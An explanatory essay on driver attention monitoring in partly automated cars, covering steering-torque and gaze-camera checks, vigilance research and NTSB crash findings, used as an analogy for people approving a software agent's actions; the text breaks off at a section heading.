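# Driver attention monitoring in partly automated cars as a model for supervising software agents

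## What the human supervisor is supposed to do

Driver attention monitoring is the use of sensors in a car to judge whether the driver is still watching the road. It matters most in cars that steer and control their own speed but still need a human to look out for trouble, such as those with Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise or Volvo's Pilot Assist. The sensors and their software make up a driver monitoring system, and any test the system uses to infer that the driver is paying attention is an attention check. Users of AI systems that write code or navigate websites have recently taken on a similar job. They watch the software work and occasionally have to respond to a prompt. Anyone who designs or evaluates such a check needs to know whether passing it from time to time shows that the person could catch a failure.

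### What the car controls and what the driver keeps

Engineers classify automated cars on a scale launched in 2014 by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. It runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a car that drives itself everywhere. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, and the driver does the rest. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a US public-education campaign, includes SAE's statement that people using these features are driving even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering, and that they must supervise constantly.

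The driver of a partly automated car still has a good deal to do. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, worked on the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. The system kept the car in its lane, held a set speed and slowed behind slower traffic, and on certain mapped highways the driver could let go of the wheel. The driver still had to spot hazards and take over when the automation failed. Some of those failures resulted from deliberate design choices. Above 65 mph, the cruise control did not slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving, because Ford worried that signs and overpasses would set off sudden braking in traffic. The owner's manual did not mention this threshold. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system,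 but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation to react to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark.

A passenger in a driverless taxi has none of these duties. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 4, the taxi's level, as "system drives, you ride", and Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor". At Level 3, the system drives and alerts the person to take over when it can no longer handle the driving, but a Level 2 driver may get no such alert.

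A partly automated car with a person supervising it may be no safer than a car driven in the ordinary way. The IIHS, an insurer-funded US research body, calls partial automation a convenience feature and sees no evidence that it makes driving safer. The NTSB cites an IIHS comparison of Nissan and BMW models in which cars with partial automation crashed no less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so the comparison is weak evidence about newer hands-free systems.

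### The same job at a keyboard

A software agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or using websites. Some steps can do irreversible damage, so many agents first stop and show an approval prompt, where the user can allow or refuse the action. The prompt typically displays the command or the proposed file change, with a button for each answer. Clicking "approve" is like keeping a hand on the wheel of a partly automated car, because it lets the work continue and may be the only sign that the user is present.

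Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop rejects valid discount codes. The agent asks permission to run the tests, edit a file, install a missing library, and run the tests again. Each request is reasonable, and the programmer, who is now answering email, approves each one within a second or two. The twelfth request is for a command that resets the database before the next test run. It looks much like the previous eleven, but the address in the command is that of the shop's live database, which contains customers' orders. The programmer has answered every prompt so far, so an attention check that counted answers would show a perfect record.

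### Notice, understand, decide, act in time

To catch a failure, the supervisor of a partly automated car or a software agent has to notice the problem, understand that the automation will not deal with it, decide to step in, and act in time. *PADA-AD Test*, a paper on a standardised test of how drivers take over from automation, describes much the same sequence for Level 2. The car may continue towards an object it has not detected, or the automation may switch off without warning. The driver has to notice this unprompted, decide to take over, and intervene well enough to prevent harm.

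Understanding the need to act should be treated as a separate part of the supervisor's job, because drivers can fail at it while looking at the danger. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) put 106 drivers through three test-track experiments with highly reliable automation that they had to supervise. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the path and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, and explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent this. The paper concludes that these drivers had not grasped that they needed to act. People on a test track may assume that the experimenters will keep them safe, so 28% is a poor guide to the rate on real roads. But the experiments show that a driver can pass checks on both hands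 and eyes and still hit what is in front of the car.

Sensors usually record whether the driver's hands are on the wheel or where the driver is looking. These readings give only partial evidence that the driver has noticed a hazard, since a driver can look at one without registering it. They do not show whether the driver has understood the hazard or decided what to do. They can show action, but only once the driver has intervened, which is too late to predict whether the driver will do so.

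A monitoring system can be badly wrong even about whether a driver is noticing the road ahead. One night in February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was driving through San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph with BlueCruise steering. A Chevrolet ahead swerved out of the lane to avoid a stationary Honda. The Ford hit the Honda and killed its driver, and the NTSB found no record that either the Ford's driver or its systems had braked or steered beforehand. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver had looked at the road for a total of one second, over three glances, but the monitoring system had classed him as attentive.

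At that speed a car covers about 110 feet every second, so acting *in time* is a separate requirement. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a post in a specialist newsletter, argues that a system that depends on a human supervisor must allow for the time people need to sense, process and react. An approval prompt puts less time pressure on the supervisor, because the software agent's action waits for an answer.

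### Why people watch reliable machines badly

Systematic research on watching began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar observers missed more of the signals as a flight went on. The observers were searching for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay, and their performance declined even though they had thorough training and strong reasons to try.

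Mackworth's answer, published in 1948, was the Clock Test. As Shalev describes it in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second, and occasionally skipped a step. Observers had to report the skips, which occurred 12 times in every 20 minutes. Some watched for two hours without a break and others for two half-hours with a rest between. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Many later experiments found the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Across a wide range of tasks the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

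Ten percent is less than the experiment's fame might suggest, but observers in these studies miss many signals from the start. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories, in which detection rates started between 67% and 85% and ended between just over 50% and about 75%.

Mackworth also tested some remedies. A half-hour break restored performance completely. Telling observers to expect more signals because an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone did not help. Telephoning them after an hour to encourage them to try harder improved performance sharply. *The vigilance decrement* attributes this improvement to the interruption, since urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This suggests that reminders in cars may help, at least for the minutes after one sounds.

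Researchers still disagree about why detections fall, and the answer affects what a sensor could detect. Signal detection theory, which psychologists applied to the problem in the early 1960s, treats each observation as a reading on a noisy scale. Real signals produce higher readings on average than non-signals, and the observer reports a signal when a reading passes some threshold. The observer's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages divided by the spread of the readings. If d′ is 2 and the readings form two bell curves of equal width, an observer whose threshold is midway between the averages catches 84% of signals and raises a false alarm on 16% of non-signals. If the threshold moves up to the signals' average, false alarms fall to about 2% and detections fall to 50%, even though the observer's sensitivity hasn't changed.

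In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that an observer's threshold for reporting a signal rose during a watch, whereas Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that the latest studies of this kind support a higher threshold, along with lapses in which the observer stops paying attention. A camera could detect the lapses in which the driver looks away, but not that a driver had become slower to believe that anything was wrong.

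People also miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row with one slightly larger disk. The share of such rows varied between 2% and 36%, and people caught a larger proportion of them when they were more common. Improving automation therefore makes the remaining failures harder for the supervisor to catch, because they are rarer. Mackworth's observers had a signal every 100 seconds on average. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, cite an analysis of one partly automated vehicle that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two to four hours at highway speed.

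McWilliams and Ward reviewed 20 papers on vigilance in partly automated driving. Drivers commonly reacted more slowly to critical events the longer they had been driving, and more slowly than people driving manually. They also reported feeling less engaged. Eighteen of the 20 papers used simulators, where a crash harms no one, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Not having to steer may be part of the cause. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* points out that steering links a driver's gaze to their hand movements, and that automation breaks this link. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites evidence that drivers in hands-off Level 2 cars look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at places where danger is likely.

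Supervision can fail even when the supervisor isn't bored. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level; for others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people with the alternating one. Automation complacency is this reduced checking by someone who has come to rely on a system. In this experiment, constant reliability brought it on, even when that reliability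 was low.

When monitoring was the only task, however, people did it very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. This seems to conflict with Mackworth's results, in which observers who had only a clock to watch still got worse over time. The tasks differed in too many ways for a clean comparison, but a plausible explanation is that people have two separate weaknesses. Their attention to a dull display fades over time, and when they have several things to do, they also shift attention away from whatever seems to be working without them. A driver on an empty highway is mainly subject to the first weakness. A driver with a navigation screen to use, or a supervisor with an inbox open beside the agent, is subject to both, and usually loses nothing by looking away.

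### Wandering minds and deliberate misuse

The NTSB distinguishes unintentional disengagement, typically mind-wandering when too little is happening, from intentional misuse, such as texting or watching videos. Its clearest example of misuse is a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which the driver was playing a game on a phone while the automation steered. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, a study based on interviews with Tesla drivers, reports both kinds. Some drivers described letting their minds wander, or even falling asleep, with Autopilot on. Others had hung weights on the steering wheel so the car would detect a hand.

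Supervisors can lose attention even when they intend to stay alert. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared people supervising a self-driving car with people driving manually, all on their usual sleep schedules. The supervisors felt sleepier, unintentionally drifted into sleep more often, reacted more slowly and had more failures of attention.

The distinction matters to a designer because a given sensor may detect one kind and miss the other. A daydreaming driver often faces the road with both hands on the wheel, which is what the sensors check for. A texting driver usually looks down, which a camera can detect unless the driver has learned to fool it. Penalties make sense against misuse but do little to help drivers who don't notice their minds wandering.

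Many cases fall between dozing and playing a game. The NTSB thinks the San Antonio driver, for example, was probably busy with the car's own navigation system, a second or so at a time, and attributes his distraction to overreliance on the automation. A programmer who approves an agent's commands between emails is doing something very similar.

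## Checking the hands: steering-wheel torque

For years, partly automated cars usually checked the driver's attention by measuring steering-wheel torque, the turning force that a driver applies to the wheel. The car's software treated that force as evidence that someone was holding on. Torque is easy to measure, but it can give a false reading of whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, and it reveals little about where the driver is looking.

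### From twist to reminder

The steering-wheel torque sensor is there for the power steering, but an attention check uses the same signal to infer that hands are on the wheel. In *Low Cost, Open-Source Testbed to Enable Full-Sized Automated Vehicle Research*, Costley, Kunz and colleagues (2017) describe the sensor in a 2013 electric Ford Focus that they converted to computer control. It contains a torsion bar, a rod that twists slightly when the driver turns the wheel. The amount of twist gives the torque, which the power steering uses to set how much its motor should help.

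Torque is force multiplied by distance from the centre of the wheel, and only force along the rim counts. A hand hanging from the right side of the wheel pulls it clockwise, and its weight alone may register. Two hands resting equally on the left and right pull in opposite directions and cancel out. A hand resting at the very bottom hardly turns the wheel. Bumps in the road also twist the bar a little, so designers have to choose a minimum torque that counts as a hand. If the minimum is too low, the system may register a pothole as a hand, but setting it high makes the system miss relaxed hands.

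The rest of the check is a countdown that restarts whenever the torque exceeds the minimum. If the countdown runs out, the car gives an attention reminder, the first visual or audible prompt. The reset rule determines which response satisfies the check and restarts the countdown. For a torque check, this is usually a nudge of the wheel. If the driver does nothing, the car escalates to stronger warnings and finally slows or stops.

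Ford's BlueCruise has a hands-required mode that works this way on most roads with suitable lane markings. According to the NTSB, the 2022 Mustang Mach-E displays its first visual warning after 15 seconds without torque, and the alerts then escalate. At 75 mph the car covers about 1,650 feet in that time. Ford also tracks the driver's gaze in this mode. Carrier Management (2017) reported that an Audi system for speeds up to 40 mph also required contact with the wheel every 15 seconds.

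The Ford in the San Antonio crash recorded two of these checks. During a ten-minute period ending about five and a half minutes before the crash, BlueCruise twice switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed a message to hold the wheel. Both times, the sensor detected torque within two seconds. The car was back in hands-free mode when it hit the Honda, so the torque check was not operating and can't be blamed for the crash. Anyone judging the driver by those two responses would have rated him highly, but minutes later he was barely looking at the road.

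### Alerts with a hand already on the wheel

The best evidence on false alarms comes from a study by the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only through steering-wheel torque. Over a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 attention-related warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

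This finding seems to conflict with a footnote in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), which states that the weight of the hands is enough for Autopilot to register them. The NTSB was describing a 2015 Model S with earlier software, so each statement may be true of the car it describes. The position of the hands could also explain the difference, because their weight produces torque only when it is unevenly balanced across the wheel.

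These alerts were false alarms about the drivers' hands, but not necessarily about their attention. A driver with one hand on the wheel may be reading a message held in the other. A more serious problem is that drivers who are often told to hold the wheel when they already are soon learn to treat the reminder as a prompt to wiggle the wheel. On the Model 3, tapping the turn-signal stalk or toggling a dial on the wheel also cleared the reminder, and drivers can do either without looking at the road. The volunteers became quicker at clearing reminders over the month, and drivers who hang weights on the wheel avoid them altogether.

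### Sensing touch instead of force

A capacitive sensor can detect a hand that applies no turning force. Hollmer and Fischer (2023), in *Hands-on detection for steering wheels with neural networks*, tested one that uses a mat wrapped around the core of the steering wheel. The mat forms part of a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, and a hand close to it raises its capacitance, the amount of charge it can store at a given voltage. Together with a coil and a second capacitor, the mat forms a circuit that oscillates at a frequency of

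$$f_0 = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{L(C_k + C_s)}}$$

where *L* is the inductance of the coil, *C*ₖ the capacitance of the second capacitor and *C*ₛ that of the mat. A touch raises *C*ₛ and so lowers the frequency. If the total capacitance rises by 2%, for example, the frequency falls by about 1%. Software then has to decide whether the change came from a hand.

Hollmer and Fischer trained a small neural network to make that decision from 200 milliseconds of readings. Their system detected every grip with one or two hands but was less reliable with light touches. It never detected two fingers on the inside of the rim, because a seam there keeps them farther from the mat, and it was also less reliable where the spokes meet the rim. It took between 108 and 294 milliseconds to register a two-finger touch and no more than 60 to register a release. An earlier torque-based system that they cite took a few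 seconds to detect that the driver had let go.

Capacitive sensors can also register a touch when no hand is on the wheel. The signal's strength varies with the driver's body weight, so some systems adjust their threshold to recent touches. Hollmer and Fischer point out that after a series of very light touches, the threshold can drop so far that hands hovering near the wheel count as holding it. Their own system avoids this by tracking how fast the capacitance changes. They also describe a Volkswagen patent that combines torque and capacitive sensors. When torque clearly shows that the driver is holding the wheel, the system records the capacitance to learn the signal that driver's hands produce.

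Touch sensing should therefore remove many of the false alarms that the IIHS volunteers experienced. It would do little about a driver who holds the wheel and looks elsewhere, since it only detects hands more accurately.

### Williston and Mountain View

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, travelling at 74 mph, hit the side of a truck that was turning left across its path at an intersection. The Tesla's driver died. The truck driver should have given way, but the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, and neither the Tesla's driver nor its automatic systems braked.

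The NTSB's data show that Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected torque seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time it was active. The driver's hands may have been on the wheel longer, given how often the later Tesla failed to detect them. Autopilot also displayed its "Hold Steering Wheel" message seven times, and six of those messages progressed to a chime. The matching counts suggest that the driver mostly touched the wheel when the car prompted him, for three or four seconds at a time. Transport Topics' *Driver Engagement Critical Issue for Cars That Steer Themselves* reported that he had ignored multiple warnings, but he seems to have responded to every one, because the second, louder chime never sounded.

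Much of the problem here was the timer. Above 45 mph, the software waited between one and five minutes before its first message, and it once went nearly six minutes between alerts without detecting the driver's hands on the wheel. If he had touched the wheel only when prompted, a 15-second countdown would have produced more than a hundred reminders on the same drive. The NTSB doubted that these would have made him look at the road. It reasoned that driving is mainly a visual task and that a driver can touch the wheel without looking up, so torque is a "poor surrogate" for engagement.

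The Mountain View crash in March 2018 supports that judgement more directly. Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane and into the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. According to Claims Journal (2020), he had complained that Autopilot repeatedly veered towards that spot, and the car's data confirmed two earlier instances. KQED reported the NTSB's preliminary findings that Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes and that the car detected his hands three times in the final minute, for 34 seconds in all, but not in the last six seconds. CNN's *NTSB* (2018) adds that the car had given two visual alerts and one audible one, all more than 15 minutes before the crash.

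A stricter timer would not have helped in those last seconds, since even Ford's 15-second countdown would have had about nine seconds left. The driver had passed the hands check for more than half of the final minute, yet the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes his failure to respond to overreliance on Autopilot and to distraction, "likely" from a phone game. The NTSB's 2026 report drops the "likely" and states that he was playing. The earlier wording fits the evidence better. Claims Journal explained that phone records showed the game was in use, but not how absorbed he was or whether he was holding the phone with both hands. The NTSB also listed the car's ineffective monitoring as a contributing cause.

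Steering-wheel torque was better evidence of attention when drivers did the steering, because steering required them to watch the road. Once the automation steers, drivers nudge the wheel only to satisfy the check, and they can do it without looking. Similarly, programmers have to give some thought to what a command will do when they write it themselves, but they can approve a software agent's command without thinking about it.

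### Why carmakers used it anyway

Cost was a good reason to start with torque. Hollmer and Fischer note that this kind of hands-on detection is inexpensive because power steering needs the sensors anyway. A capacitive wheel needs a mat and extra electronics, and a camera system needs a camera with a clear view of the driver's face. Torque checks are also easy to revise through software in cars that people already own, whereas adding a camera requires new hardware. In September 2016, four months after the Williston crash, Tesla sent its whole fleet a software update that shortened the permitted hands-off time and took Autopilot away from drivers who triggered repeated warnings.

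Torque sensing also has a privacy advantage. A torque sensor records a force, while the camera module in the San Antonio Ford saved a picture of the driver two seconds before impact, as designed. Investigators found the picture useful, but some drivers would reasonably prefer a car without such a camera. Keeping a hand on the wheel also has some value in itself, because the driver does not have to reach for the wheel in an emergency.

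Tesla could also point to NHTSA's own investigation of Autopilot and automatic emergency braking, which the agency closed in January 2017 without identifying a defect. Tesla often cited that month's government report for its figure that Autopilot had reduced its cars' crash rate by 40%, although CNN noted that the report had drawn wide criticism. The company also published quarterly data in which its drivers crashed less often with Autopilot on than when driving manually. That comparison is weak because drivers tend to use Autopilot on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. Even a real safety benefit would not show that the torque check had contributed to it, since the benefit could have come from Autopilot's steering and braking.

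The arguments about cost and privacy are too strong to dismiss as excuses, but they support torque as one input among several.

### Recommendation H-17-42

In September 2017, at the end of the Williston investigation, the NTSB recommended that carmakers find ways to "more effectively sense the driver's level of engagement" and to alert drivers when it was lacking. Recommendation H-17-42 went to Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo, and did not specify a technology. General Motors was not on the list, and its Super Cruise was about to reach customers with a camera that tracked the driver's head.

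The NTSB can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations, and the responses varied. In 2018 an NTSB spokesman told Transport Topics that Tesla had indicated it had made some improvements and was working on more. The new Model 3 had a camera facing the cabin, but Tesla hadn't said whether the camera could monitor drivers. By February 2020, Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW had explained how their systems kept drivers engaged, and the NTSB had judged their replies acceptable. Claims Journal reported that Tesla had sent no formal reply, although most recipients answer within 90 days. Tesla had, however, stayed in regular contact with the NTSB's investigators and told them about its systems.

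After the Mountain View investigation in 2020, the NTSB repeated the recommendation to the six carmakers, whose systems still relied on torque alone. In October 2021, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to Tesla chief executive Elon Musk that the company had not responded to the recommendations from four years earlier, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

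In a March 2026 report, the NTSB still listed H-17-42 as open for all six companies, rating five responses acceptable and one unacceptable. It did not name the company with the unacceptable response, though Tesla is the most likely candidate. In the same report, the NTSB called Ford's combination of torque and gaze monitoring an improvement on torque alone, because a camera gives direct information about where the driver is looking.

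## Checking the eyes: cameras that track the driver's gaze

A camera aimed at the driver's face comes closer to measuring attention than a torque sensor does. It can detect a driver who keeps one hand on the wheel while reading a message, and it makes hands-free driving possible because the check doesn't require the driver to touch anything. But a camera can only show where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. Software has to infer from this whether the driver is paying attention, and the inference can go wrong at several stages.

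### From infrared light to a verdict

A driver's face may be in darkness one minute and in full sun the next, so most of these systems supply their own light. Small lamps shine near-infrared light, which people can barely see, onto the driver's face, and the camera records the reflection. In the Cadillac CT6, the first car with General Motors' Super Cruise, the lamps are in the steering wheel and the camera is on the steering column, according to Novus Light. GM TechLink's *Super Cruise Disengages or is Unavailable*, a note for service technicians, mentions that drivers may see a dim red glow from the lamps.

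Software finds the face in each image and marks fixed points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. The spacing of these points gives the head pose, which is how far the driver has turned and tilted their head. The software then estimates how far the eyes have turned within the head, typically by comparing the centre of the pupil with the lamp's bright reflection on the surface of the eye. Adding the two angles gives the direction of the gaze. A driver who turns their head 15 degrees to the right and their eyes another 15 is looking about 30 degrees to the right, perhaps at the central screen. A system that tracked only the head would record 15 degrees, and it could miss a driver who glanced down without moving their head.

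Next, the software extends the line of sight from the driver's eyes to find which part of the car it reaches. Ford divides the driver's surroundings into zones, including the windshield, the instrument cluster, the central screen, the front side windows and the footwells. According to the NTSB, only looking toward the windshield counts as attentive. The software classifies the driver based on the sequence of zones over time. The 2022 Mustang Mach-E classifies a driver as distracted after more than five continuous seconds of looking away from the windshield, and records a confidence rating for the classification on a five-point scale.

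The Ford camera's estimate of gaze direction can be off by up to 4.1 degrees. At a distance *d*, an angular error *θ* shifts the estimated point of gaze by

$$e = d\tan\theta$$

The NTSB's test driver sat with his eyes about 36 inches from the bottom of the windshield zone. At that distance the error is 2.6 inches, which is usually small enough to distinguish a glance at the windshield from one at the instruments. At 100 feet down the road, the error grows to about 7 feet, more than half the width of a standard highway lane. The camera therefore can't distinguish a glance at a stopped car from one at the empty lane beside it.

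### Super Cruise

When GM introduced Super Cruise in 2017, it presented the system as focusing on the driver's attention, unlike steering-wheel sensors that sound alarms, according to Consumer Reports. In the same announcement, GM promised that drivers could "safely complete common tasks" such as using the navigation system or taking a phone call. That promise now looks optimistic, since a navigation screen probably distracted the Ford driver in San Antonio.

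Sources differ slightly on what the first camera tracked. GM TechLink's *Common Questions on Super Cruise Operation* explains that it followed the driver's head position to determine where the driver was looking. Springer Professional, in an article about the infrared lamps, reports that it also followed eye movement. GM's description is probably the safer guide to the 2018 car. GM's *Super Cruise 101* (2025) describes a check that the driver is facing the road with their eyes open.

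A light bar on the steering wheel shows whether the car or the driver is steering. According to *Super Cruise Steering Wheel Light Bar Indicators*, from GM's in-car assistance service OnStar, solid green means that the driver can let go, and pulsing blue means that the driver is steering. If the driver looks away for too long, the bar flashes green as a first alert. It then flashes red, and the driver must take the wheel immediately.

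At the red stage, a message also appears, with a chime or a vibrating seat. GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features* says drivers of 2021 and 2022 models cancel this warning by putting their hands on two of the wheel's touch-sensitive zones, which cover the back of the rim and four places on the front. Turning the wheel or pressing a pedal can also work, but GM made these responses harder to register so that potholes and accidental knocks would not count. If the driver does nothing, the car slows to a stop in its lane, turns on its hazard lights and calls OnStar. Super Cruise thus uses the camera to detect inattention, but the driver normally has to hold the wheel to end the most serious warning, which makes sense because by then the car needs someone to steer.

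The 2018 version also checked the driver's attention even if the driver had not looked away. After several minutes of hands-free driving, a chime might sound and a message appear among the instruments. The message disappeared once the driver had read it, and the car gave an alert if the driver didn't read it. GM said this was to confirm that the driver was paying attention and that the camera was working. The check is useful because a faulty camera could otherwise keep registering the driver as attentive, but it requires drivers to look away from the road to read the message.

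Super Cruise works only on roads that GM has mapped in detail, which keeps it away from places it can't handle. These were originally divided highways, but according to GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026), the system now also covers mapped secondary roads with clearly visible lane markings. The size of the network is less clear. In early 2025, GM expected it to reach about 750,000 miles in the US and Canada by the end of that year, but in October 2026, St. John and Householder's *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (2026) put it at over 630,000 "roads", presumably meaning miles.

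GM (2026) reported that by April 2026 nearly 750,000 vehicles across 23 models had Super Cruise and customers had driven a billion miles with it. GM gave no crash rate, so the mileage shows that people use the system but not that the camera keeps them attentive. GM also reported an average of about 24 minutes of hands-free driving per trip, although its totals for the previous year (7.1 million hours over 28.7 million trips) give an average of about 15 minutes. Either is long enough for a driver's vigilance to decline.

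GM plans to launch a version in 2028 that will let drivers look away from the road, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ. St. John and Householder report that no passenger car now in production offers this. To prepare, GM has volunteers play Candy Crush in a driving simulator and measures how many seconds they need to take back full control.

### Tesla's cabin camera

Tesla put its camera above the rear-view mirror, pointing down at the front seats. A camera there has a poorer angle on the driver's eyes than one on the steering column, but a better view of the driver's hands and lap, where a phone is likely to be. Tesla began fitting the camera to the Model 3 in 2017 but did not use it to monitor drivers until 2021. Model S and Model X cars built before their 2021 redesign have no cabin camera, so a software update can't add a gaze check.

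For several years, Tesla used both the camera and steering-wheel torque to check that drivers were paying attention. In 2024, it made the camera the main check for drivers using Full Self-Driving, its more capable system, which still requires a human supervisor despite its name. These drivers no longer had to nudge the wheel regularly as long as the camera had a clear view of their eyes. If sunglasses, a low hat brim or poor light prevented that, the car went back to checking for torque.

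### Sunglasses, blocked cameras and sleepy drivers

Near-infrared light passes through many dark lenses, so sunglasses that hide the eyes from a passenger may not hide them from the camera. Other lenses block or reflect the light, and the system can then use only the head pose. When the camera can't see the eyes, a designer can have the system treat the driver as inattentive, which will annoy many attentive people. The system can also switch to another sensor, as Tesla's does, or turn the automation off.

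Super Cruise turns itself off when its camera cannot get a clear view of the driver's face. In a February service bulletin, GM (2025) described cars with this problem. Super Cruise might start and run for a few seconds before the light bar flashed green and then red, and the driver had to take over. More often, the car displayed a message that the system was unavailable. In a September bulletin, GM (2025) said that faulty infrared lamps might cause similar failures, including shutdowns while driving. Turning the automation off is safer than assuming that an unseen driver is attentive. Giving the driver the real reason would be better still, because drivers who are warned for not watching the road while they are watching it will start to distrust the warnings.

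A camera that tracks only gaze direction can miss drowsiness, because a sleepy driver often faces straight ahead. To detect it, the camera would need to measure the eyelids. One common measure, PERCLOS, is the percentage of time for which the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils. If this happens for a total of nine seconds in a minute, the score is 15%. According to GM TechLink, the original Super Cruise could not detect drowsiness.

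The camera in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E was not designed to detect drowsiness either. Ford had a separate feature for that, but it worked by detecting irregular steering, so it was useless whenever BlueCruise was steering, which is when drivers are more likely to nod off. GM has since added a camera-based feature. According to GMC's *Driver Attention Assist*, it can suggest phoning a friend or finding a place to stop if the driver seems very drowsy, and can stop the car if the driver falls asleep. Drivers can turn the feature off in the settings.

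### Philadelphia, March 2024

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E north through Philadelphia on Interstate 95, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers farther on. Neither the Ford's driver nor its automatic systems braked or steered, and the car struck the Elantra at 72 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

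The monitoring system alerted the driver 26 seconds before the crash, after she had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. Three seconds after the alert, it registered her eyes as back on the road. Throughout the last five seconds before impact, it recorded her gaze as on the windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence.

The camera also saved one picture, two seconds before impact. It shows the driver sitting upright with her eyes open. At the edge of the frame, her left hand is holding a dark object with a straight bottom edge and curved corners. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators never had access to the phone and couldn't check whether she was using it for something else.

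In November 2024, the investigators tested whether a driver could look at a phone in that position without triggering an alert. They sat a man in a parked Mach-E, matched his posture to the picture, and had him hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. He then looked at a series of targets while Ford's equipment showed which zone the system assigned to his gaze.

| Where the driver looked | No phone | Phone held upright | Phone held sideways |
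|---|---|---|---|
| Windshield | Windshield | Windshield | Windshield |
| Just below the windshield | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments, at times windshield |
| Top of the steering wheel | Instruments | Not tested | Not tested |
| The phone | Not tested | Windshield | Windshield |

The system correctly recognised a gaze just below the windshield in almost every case, but it classed every look at the phone as a look at the road. The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so it can't capture anything between the top of the wheel and the windshield. The software can estimate that the driver is looking towards the windshield, but it can't detect a phone in the way. Its high confidence in the Philadelphia driver presumably applied only to the direction of her gaze.

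The test involved one man in one parked car, and he was three inches taller than the driver in the crash. It shows that the blind spot exists, but not how often drivers take advantage of it. The NTSB asked Ford to make its new cars distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at an object in the same line of sight. Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, already gives its best ratings only to cars whose cameras can detect a phone held near the top of the wheel.

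It is harder to say how much the blind spot contributed to the two deaths. The NTSB listed the driver's alcohol impairment first in its statement of probable cause, followed by distraction, "likely from cell phone use". It estimated that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, based on a hospital sample taken three and a half hours later. Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at 0.08. She also had cannabis in her blood, which may have worsened her impairment.

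Speed also contributed to the crash. The Ford was travelling about 27 mph above the 45 mph work-zone limit, and the NTSB partly blamed Ford for letting BlueCruise operate at that speed. Given the shape of the road, a driver could see the Elantra from at least 524 feet away. That gave her about five seconds at her speed, compared with almost eight at the limit, and the car that swerved may have blocked her view for part of that time. A drunk driver at that speed might have hit the Elantra even without a phone. A better gaze camera could have warned her about the phone, but the Ford's camera was not designed to detect impairment.

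### What the camera keeps

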